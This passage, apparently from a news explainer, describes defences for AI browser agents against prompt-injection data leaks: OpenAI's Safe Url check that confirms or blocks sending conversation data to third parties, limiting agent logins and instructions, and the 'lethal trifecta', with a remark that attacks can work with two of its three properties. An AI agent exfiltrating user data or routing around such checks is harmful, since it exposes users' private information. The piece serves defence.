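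OpenAI's Safe Url safeguard is designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI also advises people to keep its browser agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, and to give it narrow instructions instead of asking it to take whatever action their emails require.

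Removing one of the dangerous abilities helps too, though Fogel warns that researchers have shown attacks that work with only two of the lethal trifecta's three properties. For most people, the practical compromise is to let the agent read everything and draft replies to strangers but not send them, which works as long as they keep reading the drafts.
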